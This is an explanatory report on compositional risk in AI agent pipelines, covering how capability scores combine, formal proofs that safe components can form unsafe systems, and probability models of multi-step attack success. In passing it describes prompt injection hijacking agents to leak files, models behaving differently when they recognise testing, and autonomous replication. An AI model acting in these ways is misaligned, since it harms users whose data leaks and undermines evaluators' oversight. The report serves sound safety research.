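# Compositional risk in AI agent pipelines, and the missing validated method for combining capability scores

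## Capability scores, agent pipelines and the problem of combining them

Compositional risk arises from combining capabilities or components that each carry little or none of that risk alone. For example, supermarkets sell both bleach and ammonia, but mixing them releases a toxic gas. In artificial intelligence, the subject has grown with the spread of agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser or an email account. A single task may require a dozen abilities, but the tests that inform decisions about releasing a model mostly cover those abilities one area at a time.

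The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes recent progress as a shift from breakthroughs on individual tasks to systems that combine models, tools and environments. This is a broad judgement by an international group of contributors, not a measurement. If it is roughly right, separate tests cover a shrinking share of what matters.

### What a capability evaluation measures

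A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do in a particular area, such as finding flaws in software. The testers write a set of tasks, decide in advance what counts as success, run the model on each task and count its successes. If the model finds the flaw in 40 programs out of 100, its capability score is 40%. Many evaluations use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that let people compare models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) mentions a popular benchmark that grades software tasks by how long a human professional needs to do them, from seconds to answer a question, to minutes to write a function, to hours to implement a complex protocol.

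A score of 40% looks like a property of the model, but it is partly a property of the tasks. People who design exams have a standard way to pull the two apart, item response theory, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, set out its usual form for AI systems:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is how sharply the success rate rises as capability increases relative to difficulty. When θ equals b, the system succeeds half the time. If a is 1 and every task becomes two units harder, the same system's success rate drops from 50% to about 12%. A model that scores 50% on both a biology test and a hacking test is therefore not necessarily equally capable in both, because each score also depends on how hard the test is. Anyone who wants to combine the two scores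 faces this problem before any question about risk.

A second problem is that performance on one benchmark probably reflects several capabilities, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. A test of finding software flaws, for example, also requires reading, planning and tool use. Two scores may therefore partly measure the same abilities, and a formula that treats them as independent would count those abilities twice.

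Low scores also need careful interpretation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. Testers observe only performance, and Casper and Mindermann explain that it can depend heavily on the tools, memory and instructions the testers supply. Some models also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. The worst behaviour testers elicit is therefore a lower bound on the worst the system could do.

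### Thresholds, and why developers test by domain

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer judges that a model would pose severe risk without new safeguards. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, compared twelve companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine. At the time, for example, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

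Developers draw these lines domain by domain because they start from threat models, accounts of plausible routes from an AI system to a catastrophe. The most common in METR's comparison were help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research itself. Some policies added autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself across servers and earns the money to keep running. European guidance makes a similar division. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that developers who follow the EU's code must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The division is practical because testing for hacking ability takes different expertise from testing for biological knowledge, and the safeguards against a pathogen differ from those against a computer intrusion.

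One point in favour of the present practice is that a domain covers more than a single skill. In the policy that METR quotes, Google DeepMind defines each threshold as the minimal set of capabilities that a model needs to follow some path to severe harm, so the definition already includes combinations within a path. It is harder to assign a task to a domain when it needs some hacking, some persuasion and a good deal of unsupervised persistence, each below its own threshold.

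### What each part of a pipeline adds

An agent pipeline is one or more AI models working through many steps with tools, permissions and memory. For example, someone in a small office might ask an assistant to find which venues the firm hired last year, check what they charge now, and email the comparison to a colleague.

A language model alone takes in text and puts out text. It could write a plausible email about venues that do not exist, and the user would have to send it. With access to files, the model can read the real names in last year's invoices, and also anything else in the same folder, perhaps a list of salaries. Web search gives it current prices, but also text written by strangers, some of which may contain instructions that an attacker planted to hijack agents (prompt injection).

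The email account is the first part that lets the agent change anything outside the conversation. Without it, the worst result is a bad paragraph on the user's screen. Memory keeps the venue names available from the first step to the third, or from one month to the next. Running time lets the agent try again when a page fails to load. Permissions determine which folders the agent may open, whom it may email, and whether the user must approve a message before the agent sends it.

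File access with no way out leaks nothing, and an email account with no access to files has nothing private to leak. An agent with both has a route by which the salary list can leave the office, through a blunder or through a planted instruction on a web page. This is a conjunctive dependency, an outcome that needs two or more capabilities at once. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) describes the same pattern in add-ons for coding assistants. A user installs one add-on that only reads files and another that only reaches the network; each complies with a policy against leaks, and the agent that loads both inherits the union of their powers. (Spera has proved a general theorem about such cases.)

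### Abilities, tendencies and means

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "capability", what a system can do under ideal conditions, from "propensity", what it tends to do in real use. Affordances are the tools, accounts, network access, money and running time a system has to act with. Permissions are the authorisations to use them. For example, a model that writes excellent emails has a capability, but without an email account it lacks the affordance to send them, and with a read-only account it lacks the permission.

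Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate propensity with a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average the options pay $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A very cautious system takes the first and a reckless one takes the third, even if both can do the arithmetic. More capability always helps on a task that needs it, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can do damage. In tests on six families of language models, predictions that used both capabilities and propensities beat predictions that used either alone. The result supports the principle, but the tests used mild traits, such as a preference for red over blue, and deliberately easy questions, so they don't show how well it carries over to dangerous behaviour.

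How much propensity matters also depends on who directs the system. When a criminal uses an agent, the criminal supplies the intent, so the relevant tendency is how readily the agent refuses. The agent's own tendencies matter far more in accidents, which nobody intends.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, lists capabilities, propensities and affordances separately. Its definition of a source of systemic risk already allows for combinations, since it describes a factor which "alone or in combination with other factors" might give rise to such risk.

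### A score is not a risk

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Suppose, for illustration, that a fraud has a 2% chance of succeeding against a bank in a given year and would cost €5 million. The expected loss is €100,000 a year. A model's score of 70% on a fraud benchmark cannot replace any of these numbers. The model might raise the 2% chance, by an amount that depends on how many fraudsters would use it, which step it would help them with, and how well the bank defends itself.

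Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. They argue that published attempts to estimate AI risk largely measure only the model, and so often leave out the attacker's behaviour, the particular target and the pathway to harm. A fuller account would be a system-level threat profile, which sets out what harms a whole deployed system could cause, how likely they are and how severe.

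### Four kinds of combination

The easiest combination to overlook is several skills within one model. A general-purpose model may have skills in chemistry, persuasive writing and project planning, and nobody has to install anything to combine them. It is unclear whether the model can use them together over one long task.

When one agent has several tools, an inspector can in principle list them and look for dangerous pairs, provided the list stays fixed. Experimenters can also test the tools together. In one set of tests, *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) found almost no harm when add-ons ran alone but a great deal, with several models, when the same add-ons ran together.

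In a system with several agents, the dangerous pair can be split between them. One agent may have access to the files and another to the email account, and a routine summary passed between them completes the route from the files to the email account. The World Internet Conference notes that agents in such systems may divide tasks and cooperate, adapt to one another or compete, so the group's behaviour can change even if no agent's permissions do.

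An AI system can also be combined with a human who fills its gaps. The person may buy materials, do laboratory work or talk to a victim by phone, while the model supplies what the person lacks. Researchers measure this with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the AI system. No fixed capability score marks the point at which such a pair becomes dangerous, because that also depends on the person's skills. A mediocre model could be enough if it handles the exact step the person is missing, but someone without the manual skill for laboratory work could fail even with a brilliant model's help.

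Real deployments mix these. A fraud ring with two agents, each with several tools, has all four.

### Three senses of "moderate"

Much of the worry about compositional risk is that capabilities that look moderate separately could be severe when combined. "Moderate" can mean at least three things here, and the argument differs for each.

It can mean *below a developer's threshold*, but such a capability may still be considerable. On the four-step scale in Microsoft's policy, as METR quotes it, a model is at "medium" for weapons if it gives some assistance that increases the ability of a PhD-level expert to develop a known threat. Whether two sub-threshold capabilities combine into a severe risk depends on what the developer assumed about the rest of the system and on where it set each threshold, since a cautious threshold leaves room for some combination.

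It can also mean *unreliable*, as with a model that completes a step half the time. Combining unreliable steps at first reduces the danger, because a chain of steps that must all succeed cannot, on a single attempt, succeed more often than its least reliable step. Anyone arguing that the risk is severe therefore has to assume something more, such as repeated attempts or a person who repairs the failures.

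It can also mean *harmless by itself*. Reading a file is a trivial task that agents do almost perfectly, and it causes no harm until the contents can be sent somewhere. Higher or lower scores for reading and sending would be of very little use to an inspector, who would learn much more from a map of which parts connect to which.

Evidence for one sense is not evidence for the others. The salary list shows that harmless parts can make a harmful whole, but it gives no reason to think that a model that fails most hacking tasks would become a formidable attacker if it also had a moderate knowledge of biology.

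### Two questions, and what would count as an answer

Whether moderate capabilities combine into severe risk is a separate question from whether anyone can calculate the combined risk from the individual scores. If they do combine this way but nobody can calculate the risk from the scores, testers would have to examine whole systems.

An aggregation rule is a formula that turns several scores into one. Such rules are easy to calculate but can give very different results. For scores of 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is 50%, the minimum is 10% and the product is 4.5%. The scores alone do not show which of these results, if any, reflects what the system would do. Stix and colleagues, writing about loss of control, found no consensus on how to account for combinations of capabilities. They also noted that individual thresholds do not usually cover compounding, such as one capability at x% together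 with another at y%.

Researchers have responded differently to the lack of a validated method for combining capability scores. Stix and colleagues largely set the calculation aside and recommend limits on affordances, permissions and the settings in which agents work, since a firm can remove an email account today without any formula. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object to any universal formula because multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors together would obscure differences among the mechanisms of harm. Touzet and colleagues still want numbers, which let a regulator compare a risk with a limit and show which step most needs a safeguard. But they list "validated mappings" from laboratory evaluations to real-world risk among the work still to do.

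In this report, a method for combining capability scores is validated if someone has shown that it predicts outcomes that nobody used to build it. This is narrower than the engineering sense, in which verification checks that a system meets its specification and validation checks that the specification and the finished system meet the real need. The EU code has a related standard for single tests, external validity, which requires that a result can serve as a proxy for behaviour outside the test environment. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested predictions in this way on a small scale for propensities, and their estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back. The equivalent for compositional risk would be to use an agent's separate scores to predict how often it will complete a whole harmful task in a safe replica, record that prediction, and then run the task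 and count. Agreement among experts that a formula looks sensible would not be enough, and neither would a good fit to the data used to derive it.

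## Formal proofs that safe parts can make an unsafe whole

The office assistant that could leak a salary list is one example of harmless parts making a harmful whole. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves what a system of AI agents must contain for this to happen. Its central theorem is correct and very short, but several later results are wrong. One of them, if true, would have let testers use separate tests to set a limit on combined risk.

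### Capabilities, rules and closure

Spera describes a system by its capabilities and its rules. A capability is anything the system can do, such as looking up a customer's record, and the system either has it or lacks it. A rule has inputs and outputs. Once the system has all the inputs, the rule fires and the system gains the outputs. This can be drawn as a directed hypergraph, in which each capability is a dot (a node) and each rule is an arrow that may start from several dots at once.

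The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A by applying rules until nothing new appears. Someone also has to name a forbidden set of capabilities that the system must never gain. A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing forbidden.

A standard procedure computes the closure. Each rule has a counter that starts at its number of inputs. The procedure takes capabilities from a list one at a time, lowers the counter of each rule that needs that capability, and adds a rule's outputs to the list when its counter reaches zero. Spera's example is an assistant that books a trip to Paris and starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and reading the customer's profile.

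| Round | Inputs of the rules that fire | New capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | flight search, hotel search, visa check |
| 2 | profile + flight search + hotel search | best price |
| 3 | best price + visa check | flight booking |
| 3 | best price | hotel booking |
| 4 | flight booking + hotel booking | itinerary |
| 4 | flight booking | travel insurance |
| 4 | hotel booking | local activities |
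| 5 | flight booking + hotel booking + insurance | discounted package |

The rule for the best price has three inputs, so its counter starts at 3. The profile lowers it to 2, flight search to 1 and hotel search to 0. By the end, the assistant has reached all 12 capabilities. Without the profile, the counter stays at 1 and the assistant reaches only four capabilities: the request, the two searches and the visa check. With the profile alone, the assistant gains no new capabilities.

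The procedure's running time grows in proportion to the length of the rule list, because each capability enters the capability list at most once and each rule's counter falls at most once per input.

### The theorem

Take three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, of which only f is forbidden. There is one rule: u1 and u2 together give f. Then

cl({u1}) = {u1}, which is safe;

cl({u2}) = {u2}, which is safe;

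cl({u1, u2}) = {u1, u2, f}, which is unsafe.

In the office example, u1 stands for reading files, u2 for sending email, and f for sending out the salary list. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that safe parts always make a safe whole.

Two safe agents cannot become unsafe together if every rule has a single input. Suppose agents with starting sets A and B can together reach a forbidden capability f. Because each rule has one input, the chain of rules that produced f leads back to a single starting capability. That capability belongs to A or B, so one of the agents could have reached f alone and was already unsafe. In symbols, cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B). Spera states this equation only for closures that do not overlap, but it also holds when they do.

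The failure therefore requires a rule with several inputs, but having such a rule does not guarantee it. Half the rules in the Paris example have several inputs, yet no combination is unsafe because nothing there is forbidden. This contradicts the claim in a follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), that "any system with conjunctive rules will exhibit non-compositional safety".

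### Minimal unsafe sets and the test for groups

A minimal unsafe set is a combination that is unsafe but becomes safe if it loses any one member. In the three-node example, {u1, u2} is one, and {f} is trivially another. Safe parts can make an unsafe whole exactly when some minimal unsafe set has two or more members. If two agents split such a set between them, each is safe alone but the pair is unsafe. If every minimal unsafe set has only one member, any agent that holds such a member is already unsafe alone.

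Spera tests a group of agents by pooling their capabilities. The group is unsafe if and only if the pool contains a minimal unsafe set. This test catches cases that pairwise checks miss. For example, if f needs three inputs and three agents hold one each, every pair is safe but the trio is unsafe. The test assumes that agents share everything, so it can flag two agents as unsafe even if they cannot pass anything to each other.

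The test requires a list of all the minimal unsafe sets, which can be very hard to compile. Checking whether one given combination belongs on the list is much easier. For a combination of ten capabilities, a tester can compute the closure of all ten and then of each group of nine that remains after dropping one, which takes eleven runs of a fast procedure. Spera therefore locates the difficulty in the wrong place, with a theorem that this check is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems that computer scientists believe have no fast general solution.

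The main obstacle is the number of minimal unsafe sets. If a forbidden outcome needs 30 things, and each has its own two tools that can supply it, there are at least 2³⁰ such sets, more than a billion.

If the rules are known, it is easy to check one particular group without the list, by running the closure procedure once on the group's pooled capabilities. The list is for people who want to know every dangerous combination in advance, such as the owner of a store that sells add-ons for agents. Compiling it can be infeasible even when the rules are known.

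Working out which combinations are unsafe by hand is also error-prone. Spera (2026), in *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure*, applies the theorem to a telephone company's customer-service agents, with 12 capabilities and six rules. A billing agent, a service agent and a payment agent are each supposed to be safe alone, while billing and payment together can reach a forbidden bulk export of account data. But all three agents can classify a customer's request and look up the customer's record. Under the paper's own rules, classifying the request opens the billing history, classification and lookup together open the payment history, and the two histories together open the bulk export. Each agent can therefore reach the forbidden export by itself. The paper lists two minimal unsafe sets, but its rules give five. One line of a worked session lists both histories as reachable and still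 marks the state safe. These errors don't affect the general theorem, but making them in a system with only six rules is a good reason to use software for the calculation.

### The failed claim of diminishing returns

Spera also claims that adding capabilities brings diminishing returns (Theorem 8.4 in the body of the paper, 8.5 in its abstract). Write g(B) for the number of capabilities that become reachable when a system that starts from A also receives the set B:

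g(B) = |cl(A ∪ B)| − |cl(A)|

Diminishing returns, or submodularity, means that a new capability never adds more to a large collection than it would to a smaller one inside it. If this held, g(B ∪ C) would be at most g(B) + g(C), so testers could measure what each part adds and sum the results to get an upper limit on what the whole can reach.

The three-node example refutes the claim. Starting from nothing, u1 alone adds 1 reachable capability and u2 alone adds 1, but both together add 3. So u2 adds more when u1 is already present, contrary to diminishing returns. The Paris example also refutes the claim, since the request alone gives 4 capabilities, the profile alone gives 1, and the two together give 12. The proof wrongly assumes that the size of the closure must show diminishing returns in any system of this kind. That assumption fails for systems with conjunctive rules, which are the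 subject of the paper.

Some later results depend on this claim, so they fail too. The first is Corollary 8.5, in which Spera concludes that greedy planning, where a planner repeatedly picks whichever capability adds most at that moment, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. For a counterexample, suppose the planner may pick two capabilities. Options A and B together open 100 others but open nothing separately, while options C and D each open a different one. The greedy planner picks C and D, since each immediately adds 2 capabilities (itself and the one it opens), while A or B alone adds only 1. It ends with 4 reachable capabilities, when picking A and B would have given it 102.

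Theorem 14.7 relies on the same guarantee for a method of defending a system by removing rules one at a time. In the customer-service paper, Spera also uses it to argue that a greedy choice of products to offer a caller is close to the best one (Corollary 5.7). In *Spectral*, a software project for checking groups of agents, Aguilar Peláez lists the claim among the theorems to prove in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but the claim is false and so cannot be proved.

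A separate fault affects what Spera calls the paper's primary deliverable, a map of everything a system could safely gain next. The argument that the map is complete depends on Lemma 10.1, that every safe addition supplies the one missing input of some rule. The lemma fails in the three-node example, where a system that starts with nothing can safely gain u1 even though the only rule is missing two inputs at the start. The central theorem, the closure procedure and the test for groups don't use this lemma or the claim of diminishing returns.

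### How common are conjunctive dependencies?

The theorem would matter little in practice if agents rarely met rules with several inputs. Spera looked for such rules in 900 trajectories (records of the steps in a multi-tool task), 500 from the public dataset ToolBench and 400 from another, TaskBench. In 383 trajectories (42.6%, 95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%), at least one step needed two or more inputs at once. The rate was about 47% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

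TaskBench includes human-checked diagrams of which tools depend on which. For ToolBench, a program inferred the dependencies. If no chain of single-input rules could explain a capability, given what was already active in the session, the program attributed it to a combination. This method can mistake an unknown single-input rule for a conjunctive one. Two people also labelled 50 of the ToolBench trajectories by hand, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement was good, but it is only indirect evidence that the program was right about the other 450.

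The choice of data probably also raises the figure, since Spera used the multi-tool part of ToolBench and the branching tasks in TaskBench. The paper describes two more datasets as part of the study in one place and as a planned replication in another, but the reported rates cover only ToolBench and TaskBench.

All these are ordinary tasks. A flight booking that needs both a price and a visa check would count towards the 42.6%, and it endangers nobody. The figure is therefore not a rate of danger, nor an estimate of how often combinations turn out to be harmful. It suggests that the ingredient the theorem requires is common in work with several tools. (Researchers who search real registries of agent skills for risky pairs measure something closer to danger.)

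In the follow-up paper, Spera blurs this distinction by presenting the same 42.6% as a share of sessions in the telephone company's system, and by treating planning errors in the original data as cases where two safe sets together reach something forbidden. In the original study, such an error meant only that a planner had started a step before all its inputs were ready.

### Is the result new?

A logician could object that these proofs show nothing new. Rules of the form "if u1 and u2, then f" are Horn clauses, which logicians have studied for decades, and it is basic logic that a conclusion can follow from two premises together but from neither alone. Computer security applies the same idea in separation of duties. For example, a bank has one employee enter a payment and another approve it, because someone who could do both could steal. Software engineers have also long verified components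 under explicit assumptions about their environment.

Spera concedes that the link to Horn clauses is "classical" but describes the theorem as the first formal proof for combinations of capabilities. In response to the charge of simplicity, Spera argues that a minimal counterexample is a strength because it shows that more careful checks of the same kind cannot remove the problem. Spera adds that existing verification methods test a fixed assembly against a stated property, whereas the closure contains everything that a growing set of capabilities could reach. Spera partly accepts the criticism in the follow-up paper, which proves that the framework is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a logic language for databases, and restates the theorem as a program with one rule. Spera claims that this equivalence gives access to thirty years of database algorithms.

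The objection seems right about the mathematics, but the theorem is still useful, even if the result is old. It refutes the inference a developer makes when they clear each component separately and conclude that the product is safe.

Spera goes too far in concluding that any system is "structurally incomplete" if it relies only on guarantees about its components. The theorem concerns one check, whether a component can reach a forbidden outcome alone, and a stricter check can be enough. If information can leave an office only by email and no agent there can send email, no group of agents can leak the salary list, and an inspector can confirm this by checking each agent separately. The limits on affordances that Stix and colleagues recommend can work this way, though a ban on email also prevents every useful task that needs it.

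### What the framework leaves out

The framework treats each capability as either present or absent. A model that finds the flaw in 40 out of 100 programs must be classed as having the skill or lacking it, and the verdict on the whole system may depend on where someone sets the threshold. The theorem therefore supports the worry that parts harmless by themselves, such as file access, can combine into an unsafe system, but it does not show whether several unreliable skills add up to a reliable attack. The framework also leaves out severity. Each outcome is either forbidden or allowed, so a leak of one salary counts the same as a leak of all of them.

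In Spera's framework, one component also cannot restrain another. Adding a capability never makes a system safer, and in the customer-service paper Spera proves that an agent can leave a safe group without any new check. This does not hold in an office where the departing agent reviewed outgoing mail. Spera acknowledges in the follow-up that the framework does not directly cover capabilities that someone can revoke or whose meaning depends on context.

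Spera adds probability only in an extension, where each rule fires with some fixed chance. The central result still holds. If the rule for f fires 30% of the time and the tolerated level is 10%, each part alone has a 0% chance of reaching f, but the pair has a 30% chance, which is over the limit. Spera also claims a fast way to calculate such chances in general, but no fast exact method is known when several routes share an uncertain step. For example, if one step succeeds half the time and then opens two routes that both certainly lead to f, the true chance of reaching f is 50%, but treating the routes as independent gives 75%.

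The most serious omission is an account of how anyone would know the rules. In the telephone example they are simply given. For real systems Spera proposes learning them from logs, and gives a formula for how many sessions are enough:

(n^(2k) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here n is the number of capabilities, k is the largest number of inputs to a rule, ε is the tolerated share of errors and δ is the chance of missing that target. For 12 capabilities, at most two inputs per rule, 5% error and 95% confidence, Spera reports about 6,600 sessions, but the formula gives about 415,000.

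Even with enough sessions, logs record only what agents have already done, so a harmful combination that no agent has yet made does not appear in them. A list of rules could be 95% correct and still omit the rule for that combination. Capability scores would not reveal it either, because they do not show which parts connect to which.

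## The probability of completing a chain of steps

Spera's framework cannot describe an agent that manages a step seven times in ten, but probability theory can. Suppose a criminal uses an agent to get a fake invoice paid. The agent must find out who the firm's real supplier is and then write an email that convinces the clerk. In 1,000 attempts, it finds the supplier 800 times, and in half of those 800 the email works. Both steps succeed in 400 attempts out of 1,000, which is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same counting works for a chain of any length:

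P(success) = P(s1) × P(s2 given s1) × P(s3 given s1 and s2) × ...

This product rule always holds when every step must succeed, but each factor after the first has to be the step's success rate when everything before it has worked. Separate tests rarely measure that rate. Suppose an email that names the wrong supplier still convinces the clerk 5% of the time. A tester who scored the emails from all 1,000 attempts would count 410 successes. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.41 gives 33%, which is too low.

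If success at the earlier steps does not change the chance of the later ones, the steps are independent and testers can multiply the separate scores. That is reasonable when the steps need different skills, meet unrelated obstacles and pass nothing on that varies in quality. It is a poor assumption when one careful clerk stands behind several steps, or when one misunderstanding spoils them all. (Cyber ranges, simulated networks in which testers can attempt a whole attack, can supply the conditional rates directly, and some expert models of harm apply the product rule in Bayesian networks.)

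### Ten equal steps

For independent steps with the same success rate p, the chance of completing n of them is pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues turn this around in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) to find the length H at which the chance of completing the whole chain falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing ten steps | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
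|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 7 |
| 97% | 74% | 23 |
| 99% | 90% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 693 |

Raising the success rate on single steps from 90% to 97% more than doubles the chance of completing ten steps in a row. Raising it from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one point, lets the agent complete a chain ten times as long with the same chance of success. A developer who watches only single-step scores could therefore see progress level off while the agent becomes able to finish much longer attacks.

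By the same arithmetic, an unreliable agent rarely completes a long attack. An agent that succeeds at 70% of steps completes a ten-step attack about once in 35 attempts and a twenty-step attack about once in 1,250. Defenders can reduce the success rate further by adding steps. If a firm starts confirming each new bank account by phone, and the agent gets past that check half the time, the success rate of every fraud that must pass the check falls by half.

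### Retries, other routes and detection

The 3% figure is for one attempt. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 2.8% chance, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.972¹⁰⁰, or about 94%.

However, attempts at the same task are often not independent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when a GPT-5 agent was given tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed METR's data on many models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if runs were independent.

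Repeated attempts can help a fraudster who will steal from any firm much more than a saboteur with one particular target. Suppose 2.8% of firms have a weakness the agent can always exploit, and the rest have none. A hundred attempts on one firm then have the same 2.8% chance of success as a single attempt, while one attempt on each of a hundred firms has about a 94% chance of finding at least one victim.

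Retrying a failed step helps more than restarting the whole chain. If the agent can try each 70% step up to three times, and the tries are independent, it gets past each step 97.3% of the time and completes all ten steps 76% of the time. This requires the agent to notice that a step has failed, and the failure must not do lasting damage. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR researchers read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while older ones repeated the action that had failed. Careful design can make very long chains achievable. To have an even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake, an agent can make only about seven errors per ten million steps on average. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed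 such a run by splitting the work into the smallest possible pieces.

Alternative routes raise the chance of success, as retries do. If two independent ten-step routes each have a 35% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58%. The gain is smaller if both routes start with the same step, because a failure there blocks both.

Detection works the other way. If each failed attempt has a chance d of alerting a defender who then shuts the attacker out, the chance of ever succeeding is

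p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 2.8% and d at 10%, this comes to about 22%, even with no limit on the attacker's attempts. With d at 1%, it is about 74%. Capability scores don't measure d, which depends on the defender and on how noticeable the agent's failures are.

### Averages, minimums and products

Two agents with the same average score can have very different chances of completing an attack. For example, an attack might need five skills, with independent steps. One agent succeeds 80% of the time at each skill. Another always succeeds at four and never at the fifth.

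| Agent's five skills | Average | Minimum | Product | Product if a person supplies the weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 80% | 33% | 41% |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 100%, 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Working alone, the even agent completes the attack a third of the time and the uneven agent never does. With a human accomplice or a tool that does the missing step, the uneven agent always succeeds, which makes it much more dangerous than the even agent. An evaluator who ranks models by any one column will badly misjudge the risk of some deployments.

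Each rule is correct for a different task structure. The average is the success rate on a task that needs just one of the five skills, picked at random. The product is correct when the attack needs all five and they fail independently. The minimum is correct when the attack needs all five and failures are nested, meaning that whatever makes a stronger skill fail also makes the weakest one fail. If any one skill is enough, none of these rules applies, and the even agent's chance is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. Choosing a formula therefore assumes something about how the attack works, even if it is meant as a neutral summary.

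### Ord's constant failure rate

Real tasks seldom divide into steps that anyone can count. Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, suggested a way round this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He measured a task by the time a human needs for it and proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each of those minutes. The success rate on a task of length t is then

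S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. T₅₀ acts as a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the product rule for a task made of many small pieces, all of which must succeed.

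The data came from Kwa and colleagues, who had run agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. If the failure rate were constant, the 80% figure would be about 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough to 15 given the noise. His curve, which has one adjustable parameter, fit the data roughly as well as METR's two-parameter logistic curve on a logarithmic time scale. But he compared the fits by eye and called the results "merely suggestive".

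Earlier results already suggested that the failure rate is not constant. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, whereas a constant rate implies about three times. Humans also did better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate at 12 hours was still above 20%.

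Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change as a task goes on:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1, falls during the task if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. A κ of 0.63 to 0.82 would produce the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues had found. In February 2026, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant rate.

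The difference has a large effect on estimates of the risk from a long attack. If an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour, its chance of completing a ten-hour task is 0.1% with a constant failure rate and 6% with a κ of 0.6. But the longest task it can complete 99% of the time is shorter with a κ of 0.6, at about 3 seconds rather than 52. Ord added that METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull but implies a 99% horizon 20 times as long, and that the data are not enough to tell which is right. METR (2026) later compared how well a range of curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and the Weibull and most of the logistic versions did about equally well.

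### Why the curve cannot settle the matter

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern as Hamilton's fit, so the fit does not show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and an agent has a constant failure rate within each task, with a half-life of ten hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones. It succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks. A single constant rate would then imply 4% success at ten hours, but the agent actually succeeds on 25%, nearly all of them easy, so its failure rate appears to fall with time even though it is constant within each task.

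Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proved that a Weibull curve with κ below 1 is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or even rise within each task. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these cases. Repeated runs of the same task help because they show how much tasks differ from one another, but only under further assumptions. Under those assumptions, Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate in METR's data, and found signs of a rising rate for several leading models. In the newer of METR's two datasets, those signs disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that humans had actually timed.

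The time axis is also unreliable. METR estimated that 80% of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of the true length. METR's (2026) enlarged task set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had measured times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rises steadily. A failure rate per minute therefore means something different at different task lengths.

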